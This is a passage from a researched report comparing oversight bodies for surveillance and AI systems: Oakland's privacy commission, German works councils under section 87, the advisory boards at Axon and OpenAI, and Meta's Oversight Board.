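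Oakland's commission is stronger than many of these boards because the law requires departments to consult it, and many of its members work in privacy or technology. But in 2021 it had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and the one city employee assigned to it had other duties. Seattle's privacy programme had 18 staff, three working full time on its surveillance ordinance, although they worked for the city and not for the community group. Reem Suleiman, an Oakland commissioner, asked what good the commission was if it had to judge from "inaccurate or incomplete information". Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general who could examine the data. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, blamed the problems on misunderstandings and denied that departments were deliberately obstructing the commission.

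The best argument for mandatory review is that it forces disclosure even when the council rejects the advice. Oakland residents learned about the cell-site simulators, the FBI's access and the overlong storage of scans because the police had to answer to the commission. The 638 million figure comes from an annual report that the ordinance requires. Residents used the figure to oppose a police request to expand the permitted reasons for searching the data, in comments that the City of Oakland published in July 2026. According to the Oakland Observer, the same report shows that dozens of other agencies, some outside California, could search the scans. That gave residents a reason to check the assurances the police had given the council in December.

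Disclosure has limits, since a council can read an unflattering report and approve the system anyway. A law could also require all these reports without creating a commission. The commission adds people who read the reports, notice what is missing and keep asking for it, as Hofer did for years.

That depends on the commission having enough members. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September, the month before the Flock vote, listed two of the nine seats as vacant, and the commission still listed both as vacant in November. Under the 2016 ordinance, the council may fill a vacancy itself if the mayor proposes nobody within 90 days. The commission's draft minutes show that five members, the minimum for a valid meeting, voted in June 2026. When two new nominees came before the council in July, a resident objected in comments to the City of Oakland that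 both worked for the same company, one in a leadership role over the other.

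## German works councils and AI at work

If a German workplace has a works council, the employer needs its consent to introduce software capable of monitoring staff. If talks fail, the employer has to put its case to a conciliation committee, to which the employer and the works council nominate equal numbers of members. The employer cannot move ahead just by waiting, whereas Oakland's police can go to the city council if the privacy commission has not given its advice within 90 days.

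### Election, money and protection

A works council represents the employees of one workplace. Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees can elect one in any workplace where at least five permanent employees can vote. Employees aged 16 or over can vote, and so can agency workers whose assignment lasts more than three months. Elections are by secret ballot, normally every four years. Senior managers, such as those who can hire and fire on their own authority, cannot vote or stand for election. Large employers usually have a works council, but fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces overall do. Public authorities have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal staff council law contains no specific provisions on AI.

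An insurance office with 600 employees would have 11 works councillors, at least two of them released from their normal jobs to do council work full time. The employer keeps paying their wages and covers the council's expenses, including rooms and office staff. Employees may not contribute money, so the council depends on the employer for funds, but the law requires the employer to pay.

Germany's Protection against Dismissal Act bars employers from dismissing works councillors with ordinary notice during their term or for a year afterwards. To fire a sitting member for serious misconduct, the employer needs the works council's consent or a labour court ruling in its place. By these standards, works councillors are far more independent than most data protection officers, whom the employer appoints.

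The Works Constitution Act prohibits rewarding or punishing works councillors for holding office, but an employer can still try to win them over. In 2007 a court convicted Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former personnel director, over secret bonuses to the head of the company's works council. A works council must also cooperate with the employer for the good of both the staff and the business, and it may not call a strike.

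### What the law gives a works council

The Act mentions artificial intelligence in three provisions, as Freshfields points out. Parliament added them in 2021. Works councils' strongest power over AI comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which doesn't mention AI.

| Provision | What the works council gets |
|---|---|
| Section 90 | Information and documents about planned AI use, and consultation early enough to affect the plans |
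| Section 80(3) | An outside expert when it has to assess AI |
| Section 95(2a) | Approval of guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss, even if AI helps draft them |
| Section 87(1) no. 6 | A joint decision on introducing and using technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance |

Section 90 gives the works council only a right to be consulted. Section 87 gives it a right of co-determination, meaning that neither the employer nor the works council can decide alone. Section 87 covers devices "designed to monitor" employees, but the courts have long read this as devices suited to monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) explains that the right therefore applies to most software, because most software records who did what.

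To use its right to an expert, a works council normally has to show that it needs outside advice. In November 2025 a regional labour court decided that a works council did not need an expert to draw up a pay scheme, according to Loschelder's *Keine Erforderlichkeit der Hinzuziehung eines externen Sachverständigen zur Erstellung einer betrieblichen Vergütungsordnung* (2026). For AI, the law presumes the need and the employer cannot dispute it. But the two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what the work covers and what it costs, as Zöllner explains, so an employer can stall by arguing about the fee.

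### A meeting assistant at an insurance office

Suppose the insurance office wants to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to write the minutes of its video meetings. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives Copilot as an example of a helpful tool that works councils often resist because it is labelled "artificial intelligence". In this case the resistance has a legal basis, because the minutes show who said what and a manager could use them to judge who contributes.

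The employer has to tell the works council about the project at the planning stage and hand over the documents. The works council asks for an expert, who might find that the software stores transcripts for a year and lets department heads search them by name. The works council could then accept the minutes but insist on deleting the transcripts after a few days, or agree to a trial with two volunteer teams before deciding on the rest. Negotiations over IT systems typically take months, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025).

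If the talks succeed, both sides sign a works agreement, for which employers' associations and unions publish templates. The *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), from vbw, a Bavarian employers' association, uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, covers all employees except senior managers, sets out a procedure for introducing new systems, and provides training during working hours at the employer's cost. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide from IG Metall, Germany's largest union, covers a system's whole life and adds a procedure for later changes. This matters for a product like Copilot because, long after both sides have signed, the vendor can add a feature that scores participants.

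For the insurance office, the finished agreement might fix:

- the permitted purposes, such as minutes and summaries, and a ban on using them to assess or discipline anyone
- who can read the transcripts, and when the employer deletes them
- whether a participant can have the assistant switched off
- what the employer must report before it activates a new function

An agreement that borrows the AI Act's definition of AI might not cover a program like Robodebt. Gerst points out in *KI und Macht*, a presentation for IG Metall, that the definition is broad but that a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Section 87 would still apply if the program could monitor staff.

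A works agreement binds the employer directly, and employees cannot give up their rights under it unless the works council agrees. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice. On matters such as monitoring, though, its terms continue until a new agreement replaces them, so the employer cannot cancel the agreement and then use the software as it likes.

### When the talks fail

Either side can take a dispute over monitoring to a conciliation committee. The employer and the works council each choose the same number of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints the chair. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The employer pays the committee's costs.

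The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. In the Copilot dispute, it might allow minutes but prohibit searchable transcripts. Its decision replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court by arguing that the committee exceeded its powers.

The works council can therefore stop a deployment, but only until the committee decides. The committee must act "without delay", but the law sets no deadline. Finding a chair and dates can take a while. Courts sometimes shorten the process. In *Einsetzung einer Einigungsstelle ohne vorherige Verhandlungen und Hinzuziehung eines Gewerkschaftsbeauftragten* (2026), a restructuring case, the labour court in Weiden (ArbG Weiden) held that a committee can begin work in exceptional cases even if the two sides have not negotiated.

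KPMG Law's *Erfolgreiches Change Management in der HR Abteilung* (2025) warns that an employer that launches the software without an agreement or a committee decision risks an interim injunction banning its use. Amsterdam's benefit recipients had no similar way to block the city's pilot, which went ahead against their advice.

### Why a works council lost over ChatGPT

The first German ruling on works councils and ChatGPT went against the works council. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, had encouraged staff to try generative AI and published guidelines on its intranet. Employees could use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim order banning the tools and making the company take down its guidelines.

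The court refused on 16 January 2024. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* lists the three parts of section 87 that the court considered: conduct at the workplace, monitoring, and health protection. On conduct, the court treated the AI guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can give alone, rather than rules about how employees behave towards each other, which require co-determination. It also saw no specific danger to health.

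The argument about monitoring failed because employees used ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The company had not installed it and could not see what they typed. Bird & Bird reports that the court therefore saw no risk of surveillance by the employer. OpenAI might collect the data, but section 87 protects employees from monitoring by their employer, which could not get the data from OpenAI.

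The reasoning is sound on those facts, but it gives employers an odd incentive to have staff use private accounts. A company that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff can control security and keep business data out of training, but it may also be able to see usage records, which would probably bring in the works council. A company that has staff use their private accounts avoids that negotiation but loses control of its data. The ruling came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and other courts do not have to follow it. Schulke and Papke, who wrote *Germany*, are the lawyers who obtained the decision, so their account may be somewhat favourable to it.

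### Rulings since Hamburg

No higher court seems to have ruled on a generative AI tool since then, but two later decisions affect how much works councils can do about AI.

The Regional Labour Court in Hesse held that works councils have no enforceable right to co-determine data protection itself. GÖRG welcomes the ruling and expects quicker negotiations, because data protection is what employers and works councils usually argue about. Under this ruling, the insurance office could refuse to bargain over the wording of its privacy notice, for example, but it would still have to agree on monitoring with the works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* cautions that other regional courts may decide differently.

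In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that bicycle couriers directed by an app cannot elect their own works council in cities where the company has no local management, according to Buse's *BAG on platform work*. Eurofound's *Germany* (2026) adds that these couriers count as part of the central operation or the nearest hub city, and describes this as an advantage because the works council then always deals with managers who can make decisions. But software controls these couriers' working day more closely than most people's, and their representatives may work in another city.

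### Whether works councils change anything

A signed agreement is better evidence of influence than most advisory boards can offer, because it contains limits the employer accepted. But it doesn't show what the employer would have done without the works council. The insurance office, for example, might have deleted its transcripts anyway to comply with the GDPR.

Surveys give limited evidence about the role of works councils in AI deployment. Gerst presents an IG Metall survey from autumn 2025, covering 2,600 establishments, which included a question to works councils about where employers used AI. The answers show how far AI has spread, but not whether works councils had any say. The respondents were also works councils in touch with the union, so the survey leaves out every workplace without a works council.

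*The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports an OECD survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including Germany. Workers reported better results from AI where employers had consulted staff or their representatives. But employers that consult may treat their staff better in other ways, so the survey cannot show that consultation caused the difference.

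Studies of adoption also disagree. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung reports in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that companies with co-determination digitise more successfully. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German establishments and found that those with works councils had significantly less digital technology than otherwise similar ones. The exception was establishments where many employees did physically demanding work, where works councils seemed to encourage it. This may mean that works councils support technology that reduces physical strain and resist technology used to monitor or replace workers. However, the data came from a single year, and employees may be more likely to form a works council when they already distrust management.

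A quasi-experiment, in which a change in the law sorts similar companies into two groups, avoids much of this problem. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used a German reform that freed stock corporations founded after August 1994 from having to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Slightly older stock corporations had to keep their worker directors. The study found no effect on wages, and investment was no lower in the companies with worker directors and if anything higher.

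That result weakens the general fear that giving workers power drives investment away. It is weaker evidence about AI or works councils, because directors with a third of the seats can always be outvoted, whereas a works council can hold up a system under section 87. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the wider research, including work on works councils, and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that co-determination laws give workers little real authority. If so, larger effects might be found under section 87, but there seems to be no comparable quasi-experiment on works councils and AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how many harmful systems section 87 has improved or how many useful ones it has delayed.

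### Complaints from both sides

Employers complain mostly about delay. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns companies that works councils' rights may significantly affect their timelines. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, objects in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that section 87 covers any AI that could in theory monitor staff. It asks for a threshold that would exempt trivial cases and for a change to the rule on experts.

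The complaint is partly fair. A translation tool that happens to log user names probably doesn't need months of bargaining. But if the employer decides which cases are trivial, it has the same temptation to understate risk as the housing office that rates its own remaining risk. The employer and the works council can already write a list of exempt uses into a works agreement, which would save time and avoid that problem.

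Unions complain that works councils hear about AI too late and know too little about it. Koehne et al. (2023) held a workshop with 26 people involved in co-determination, who described inadequate information about AI projects and the lack of an agreed definition of AI. The workshop was too small to show how common these problems are, but other accounts are similar. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, finds that few companies have rules on AI and that works councils in smaller firms lack the time to negotiate them. Works councils in larger companies may still have difficulties. Kuttner (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, describes the view from the central works council at Siemens, a company that uses AI in all its parts and buys and writes software around the world.

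A works council with two full-time members cannot examine each of these systems separately. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a union-linked labour law institute, therefore argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils are doing their best but need standards set above company level. Such standards would also help the many workplaces with no works council.

German employers and unions disagree about how much say works councils should have. In September 2026 employers called for faster procedures and limits on works council participation in certain cases, such as crises and restructuring, as dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports. The union IG Metall rejected the idea, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). In December the main employers' and union confederations agreed on a joint position about AI's opportunities for the economy but not on co-determination,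 as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports. Cooperation is easier at a smaller scale. In November the service union ver.di and a research institute published ten joint principles on AI at work in Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026).

### People outside the workforce

Works councils answer to employees, but many of the people affected by an employer's AI are not employees. Suppose the insurance office buys a second system, which recommends whether to pay customers' claims. The works council can bargain over how closely the software tracks the claims staff, but it has no right to co-determine how often the software wrongly recommends refusing a sick customer's claim, although it might raise the matter informally.

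The interests of staff and customers can also conflict. An investigator trying to find out why the office refused valid claims would want records of which employee accepted or overrode each recommendation. The same records would let a manager rank employees by how often they disagree with the software, which a works council should try to prevent. An agreement could keep the decisions and hide the names, but nobody in the negotiation has the job of asking for that on the customers' behalf.

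The works council has power over how the employer selects job applicants, but applicants have no vote in its elections. Recruitment guidelines need its approval, and it could use this power to remove a criterion that an AI tool had proposed and that disadvantages older applicants. In companies with more than 20 employees, it can also refuse consent to a hire if there is reason to expect that existing staff will lose their jobs as a result without good cause. This reasonably protects existing staff, but the applicant who is turned down has no representative in the decision.

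## Company advisory boards at Axon and OpenAI

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up advisory boards voluntarily, chose the members and kept the right to overrule them. German works councils, by contrast, get their powers from law, and employees elect their members. Axon's board voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones in 2022, and OpenAI's council reportedly opposed an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in 2026. Both companies continued with their plans at first. Axon paused the drone project only when most of the board publicly resigned. OpenAI shelved adult mode after staff and investors had also objected and its engineers had run into problems.

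### Axon's promises to its board

Axon created its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new police technology, but the board could not approve or reject products. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members and later added people they suggested. The 11 members in 2019 came from fields such as computer science, law enforcement and civil liberties. Axon offered each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that ran the meetings. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

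Axon promised, in written operating principles, to discuss any ethically risky product with its advisory board before launching it, and to explain what data had trained its algorithms and how people might misuse them. The principles set no penalty if Axon broke them. Board members signed non-disclosure agreements about unreleased products, but could speak freely once a product was public. The board reported that Axon had never refused it information. Oakland's police, by contrast, had refused information to the city's privacy commissioners.

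### The advice on facial recognition

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to add facial recognition to body cameras. Members concluded that the technology was too unreliable in real conditions and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. They would reconsider once it was far more accurate and worked equally well across groups. Axon accepted the advice, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

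The members later counted this among their successes, but Axon may have given up little by agreeing. The company had told them that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, cited technical limits as well as ethics in a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The board noted that a body camera's battery could not power continuous face scanning for a whole shift. Axon might well have waited anyway. The public commitment still mattered, because Axon would have to explain any change of course.

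The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. That is a better sign of influence because the tool already existed, though only the members have given an account of why Axon withdrew it.

### A year of work on one drone

In 2021 Axon told its advisory board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by nine former board members, describes the review. The board spent more than a year on the review and considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was using a drone to get the Taser closer to an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person may use a gun instead.

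Members of Axon's advisory board designed a trial with strict conditions. A human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Local legislators would have to authorise the programme, and the public could see video of each incident. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial, even assuming Axon would meet every condition.

The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight opponents accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that police would keep to the conditions. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired from one often find work at another.

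Some members also worried that officers would use force more often if they could use it from a distance. Research on ordinary Tasers was inconclusive. One study found that after Chicago officers received Tasers, total use of force rose by 10% and gun use did not fall. It also found that force declined after Axon changed its training materials. Another found that officers in Las Vegas replaced more serious force with Tasers, but only in training exercises.

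### Drones for schools

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones might wait in the ceiling until a remote operator, guided by cameras around the building, flew them at an attacker. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that only another person with a gun could currently stop a mass shooter, as Fortune (2022) reported.

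The board had never assessed armed drones in schools. Axon told members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman says he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting them. The members called the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult them, and the operating principles support that claim. Axon's announcement, reproduced by UAS Vision, did acknowledge the earlier disagreement by mentioning the majority's vote.

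Wael Abd-Almageed then told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving the 12-member board. Smith announced a pause after that, on Sunday 5 June, according to the Reuters story in Al Arabiya, *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their resignation statement the next day. Smith said that public discussion had given the company a "deeper appreciation" of the issues (PBS, 2022), and he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted by Police Magazine.

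The resignations probably stopped Axon, although the board's vote had not. Only days earlier, Smith had told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But many people had also protested on social media, as EFF (2022) noted when thanking them, and Smith's statement mentioned only "feedback". Messages among Axon's executives from 2 to 5 June could show whether they had decided to pause before they heard about the resignations, and whether customers or investors had complained. Axon also gave up fairly little by pausing, because the drone was years from sale.

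### What Axon did next

Axon did not abandon the idea of Taser-equipped drones. Friedman and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that Smith was meeting teachers and policymakers to win acceptance for armed drones. That July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive seller of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon had shipped no Taser-equipped drones by the time of its 2022–23 annual report, and there seems to be no public record of a sale since.

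In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent but says it reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that Axon's website did not include the council's operating principles and no longer had the old board's reports. Axon has since posted a report on the council's work in 2023.

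Axon returned to facial recognition in December 2025, when it began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras to look for 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as being dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants. Staff analysed any matches later at the station, and the officers did not see them, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado.

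In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) describes the trial as research, not a launch. He argues that the technology has become much more accurate and that Axon is proceeding with "insights" from its new council, but he does not report what the council advised. The 2019 advice allowed Axon to return to facial recognition once it worked equally well for everyone, so doing so does not in itself contradict that advice. But Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman asked the company to publish its evaluations, which as chair he could have requested before the trial began.

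One of the technical obstacles is also shrinking. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a body camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced an advisory council on 14 October. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists its eight members, who were mostly researchers in psychology, mental health and people's use of technology. OpenAI wanted them to help define healthy interactions with AI, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. By its account, individual members had already helped it choose which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages it sends when a teenager may be in distress. These contributions were substantive, but the company had already decided to build the controls.

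Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed the launch to early 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans. The members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They reportedly warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would manage to access the erotic mode. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the council's advice, so this account of the meeting depends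 on the Journal.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors, though not all of them would have looked for erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

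In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. By September it still had not set a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and people who asked for erotica were still subject to the old restrictions.

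### Why OpenAI stopped

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) draws on the Financial Times and describes several pressures besides the council. The table lists these pressures alongside the Journal's findings, with the evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Possible reason | What the press reported | Evidence that would support it |
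|---|---|---|
| Council's advice | All members objected in January | Internal records from March that cite the council |
| Staff | Some feared compulsive use and doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission | Managers' replies to those concerns, with dates |
| Investors | Some saw little profit for the risk, according to two unnamed people | Messages from investors shortly before the decision |
| Age checks | Software mistook about 12% of minors for adults | A launch soon after the error rate falls |
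| Training problems | Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts | A launch soon after engineers fix the filters |
| Lawsuits | At least eight alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death | Legal advice against the launch |
| Business priorities | OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, in the same week | Cuts to similar products that no adviser had opposed |

The timing suggests that the council's advice alone was not enough to make OpenAI shelve adult mode. OpenAI heard the advice in January and kept working on the feature for at least another month. It shelved the feature only after the Journal had made the objections public, so the members may have had more influence through the newspaper than in the meeting. But the same article also revealed problems with the age checks, which would have worried OpenAI's lawyers and investors whatever the council thought.

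One sign that the council had some influence is that OpenAI told the Financial Times it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode. Emotional dependence was one of the council's main objections, and better age checks would not address it. But staff had reportedly raised similar worries about compulsive use and chatbots displacing real relationships, so the council probably added to the pressure without deciding the outcome. If OpenAI launches adult mode as soon as its age checks improve, with no published research on attachment, that would suggest the council's objection mattered little.

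By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members of the council, no longer including Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) identified Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Hiring an adviser gives her expertise a permanent place in the company, and nothing suggests that Johansen softened her advice to get the job. But members who might want to work for OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a council could reduce that incentive by barring members from taking such jobs for a year or two.

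### Why the members were experts

No law required either company to let affected people choose the members of its advisory board. An election would have been difficult even for a willing company, because nobody has a list of the people a police drone might target, and many of ChatGPT's users are children. Experts are also easier to recruit, can judge technical claims, and often have reputations that make a board look serious.

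Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. In a letter published by EFF (2018), a coalition of such groups told the new board that an ethics process "will have no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. It wanted the board to include survivors of imprisonment and police violence. In 2019, the board acknowledged that it did not represent everyone with an interest in Axon's products and said it had "at least one member from affected communities".

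In 2021 Axon formed the Community Advisory Coalition, a separate group of community leaders, to comment on its products (Axon, 2022). The ethics board had urged it to do so, according to the members who resigned. A shareholder proposal quoted by The Markup accuses the company of failing to seek meaningful input from either group before it announced the school drones. The pupils and parents whom the drones would have affected most had no representative on the ethics board.

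The council that replaced both bodies comes closer to what the coalition had asked for. Its members include two Americans who have been in prison and a mother whose son died from gun violence. But Axon has more control over this council than it had over the old board, so affected people gained seats on a less independent body. No one sits on OpenAI's council as a user, parent or teenager. The company plans to bring teenagers and families together with the American Psychological Association, which would let them share their views but give them no formal role in decisions about launches.

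### Access and credibility

The best argument for a company board is that its members see products while changes are still easy to make. Axon's board had known about the company's armed drones since 2021 and had worked out detailed safeguards before the public learned of them in June 2022. Former members could then explain the risks in a long report that legislators and other manufacturers can still use. A regulator or an outside campaigner would have had only a press release to start from.

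Confidentiality also helps both sides speak candidly. Axon's engineers answered detailed questions about unfinished products, which they would have been very unlikely to do in front of competitors or journalists. The board told Axon things its police customers were unlikely to say, such as that the community was its real customer.

Smith defended the board's purely advisory role by arguing that if it could bind the company, Axon would have to appoint more members who favoured its police customers, which would defeat the purpose of having critics. He has a point, since companies rarely give a veto to people they expect to disagree with. But a company can give a board limited binding power, as Meta did by letting its Oversight Board bind it on individual cases.

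Critics object that such a board lends the company credibility without having any power. The Ford Foundation, in a guide to judging technology vendors, warns about companies that treat advice as a checklist without "teeth" and cites the Axon resignations as further reading. For example, Smith's reference to his new council's "insights" reassures readers that independent people have looked at facial recognition, but readers cannot tell whether those people approved. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked with the old board, also found it "very problematic" to depend on companies to create such boards. Ryan Calo, a former member, thought ethics needed law as a backstop.

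Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends on what the company has to disclose. If a board can publish its advice, outsiders can check the company's claims about that advice. Axon's first board published three reports. If a board cannot publish, the company decides what the public hears about its advice, and it is hard to answer the charge that the board lends the company credibility.

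### Resignation and publicity

When a company ignores its advisers, they can still resign and explain why. Resigning works because the company has been using their reputations. Customers, employees and investors may not follow a dispute about drone policy, but they notice when nine of 12 ethics advisers leave in the same week. Axon's ethics advisers achieved more by resigning than through a year of work and an 8–4 vote.

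The advisers could resign only once. By leaving, they lost access to Axon's unfinished products, and their non-disclosure agreements still covered anything the company had not made public. Axon could then choose a new council with more modest expectations. When Axon returned to facial recognition, Friedman could criticise the trial in the press, as any other law professor could. Advisers can threaten to resign more than once, but a company will stop taking the threat seriously if they never carry it out.

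Leaking has a similar drawback. The council's objection to adult mode reached the public without any reported resignation, though nobody has established who told the Journal. A company that suspects its advisers of talking to reporters will probably tell them less about its next product, and tell them later. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). An outside group can publish such a test every year because it has no council seat to lose, but it can do so only after the product is released.

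A board could use publicity repeatedly if its rules guaranteed the right to publish. Axon had agreed to a public report on the drone vote, but it did not have to wait for the report, and it announced the school drones before the board members had explained the reasons for their vote to the company.

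## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to remove or restore a post whenever its Oversight Board tells it to. Neither Axon nor OpenAI gave its advisers a similar power. The board also publishes its decisions, so its members can criticise the company without resigning. Since 2021 it has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. But Meta writes the rules that the board applies and decides the board's future funding.

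Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018, when the company was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested users' data, and over its own part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the board was born "out of utter crisis".

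### From a deleted post to a ruling

Suppose Meta deletes a Kenyan teacher's Facebook post about police violence because it includes a bloody photograph. The teacher must use up Meta's own appeals before going to the Oversight Board. If Meta stands by the deletion and the post is eligible, the teacher gets a reference number and has 15 days to ask the board for a review (Oversight Board bylaws, 2025). Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal in the same way.

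A committee of board members picks the cases, normally within 90 days. It favours posts that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Meta can refer cases too, but the board may turn them down.

If the committee takes the teacher's case, it goes to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the reasons for the deletion. The panel can consult outside experts and ask advocacy groups for briefs. It votes in private, and nobody may abstain. The whole board then sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing the case, so the teacher could wait about six months. An expedited review takes at most 30 days.

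Most people who appeal never get a ruling. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the board's decisions as a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. Even if there were only two million requests, 200 decisions would be one in every 10,000. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the board's creation from inside Facebook, considers this criticism misguided because many appeals concern plain errors that Meta willingly corrects. That is a fair defence of the board as a policymaker, but it doesn't help a teacher whose case the committee doesn't select.

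People without an active Facebook or Instagram account cannot appeal to the board, so someone falsely accused of a crime in a viral post may have to find a friend with an account to report the post and appeal. The bylaws also exclude private messages, everything on WhatsApp, and cases where a ruling to allow unlawful content could lead to government action against Meta.

### What Meta must obey and what it must answer

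If the panel sides with the teacher, Meta has seven days to restore the post, unless that would break the law. Meta also has to look for identical posts in similar contexts and treat them the same way if it has the capacity.

The panel might also recommend, for example, that Meta rewrite its rule on violent images in news reports. Meta can refuse the recommendation but must respond publicly within 60 days, which is a form of reasoned reply.

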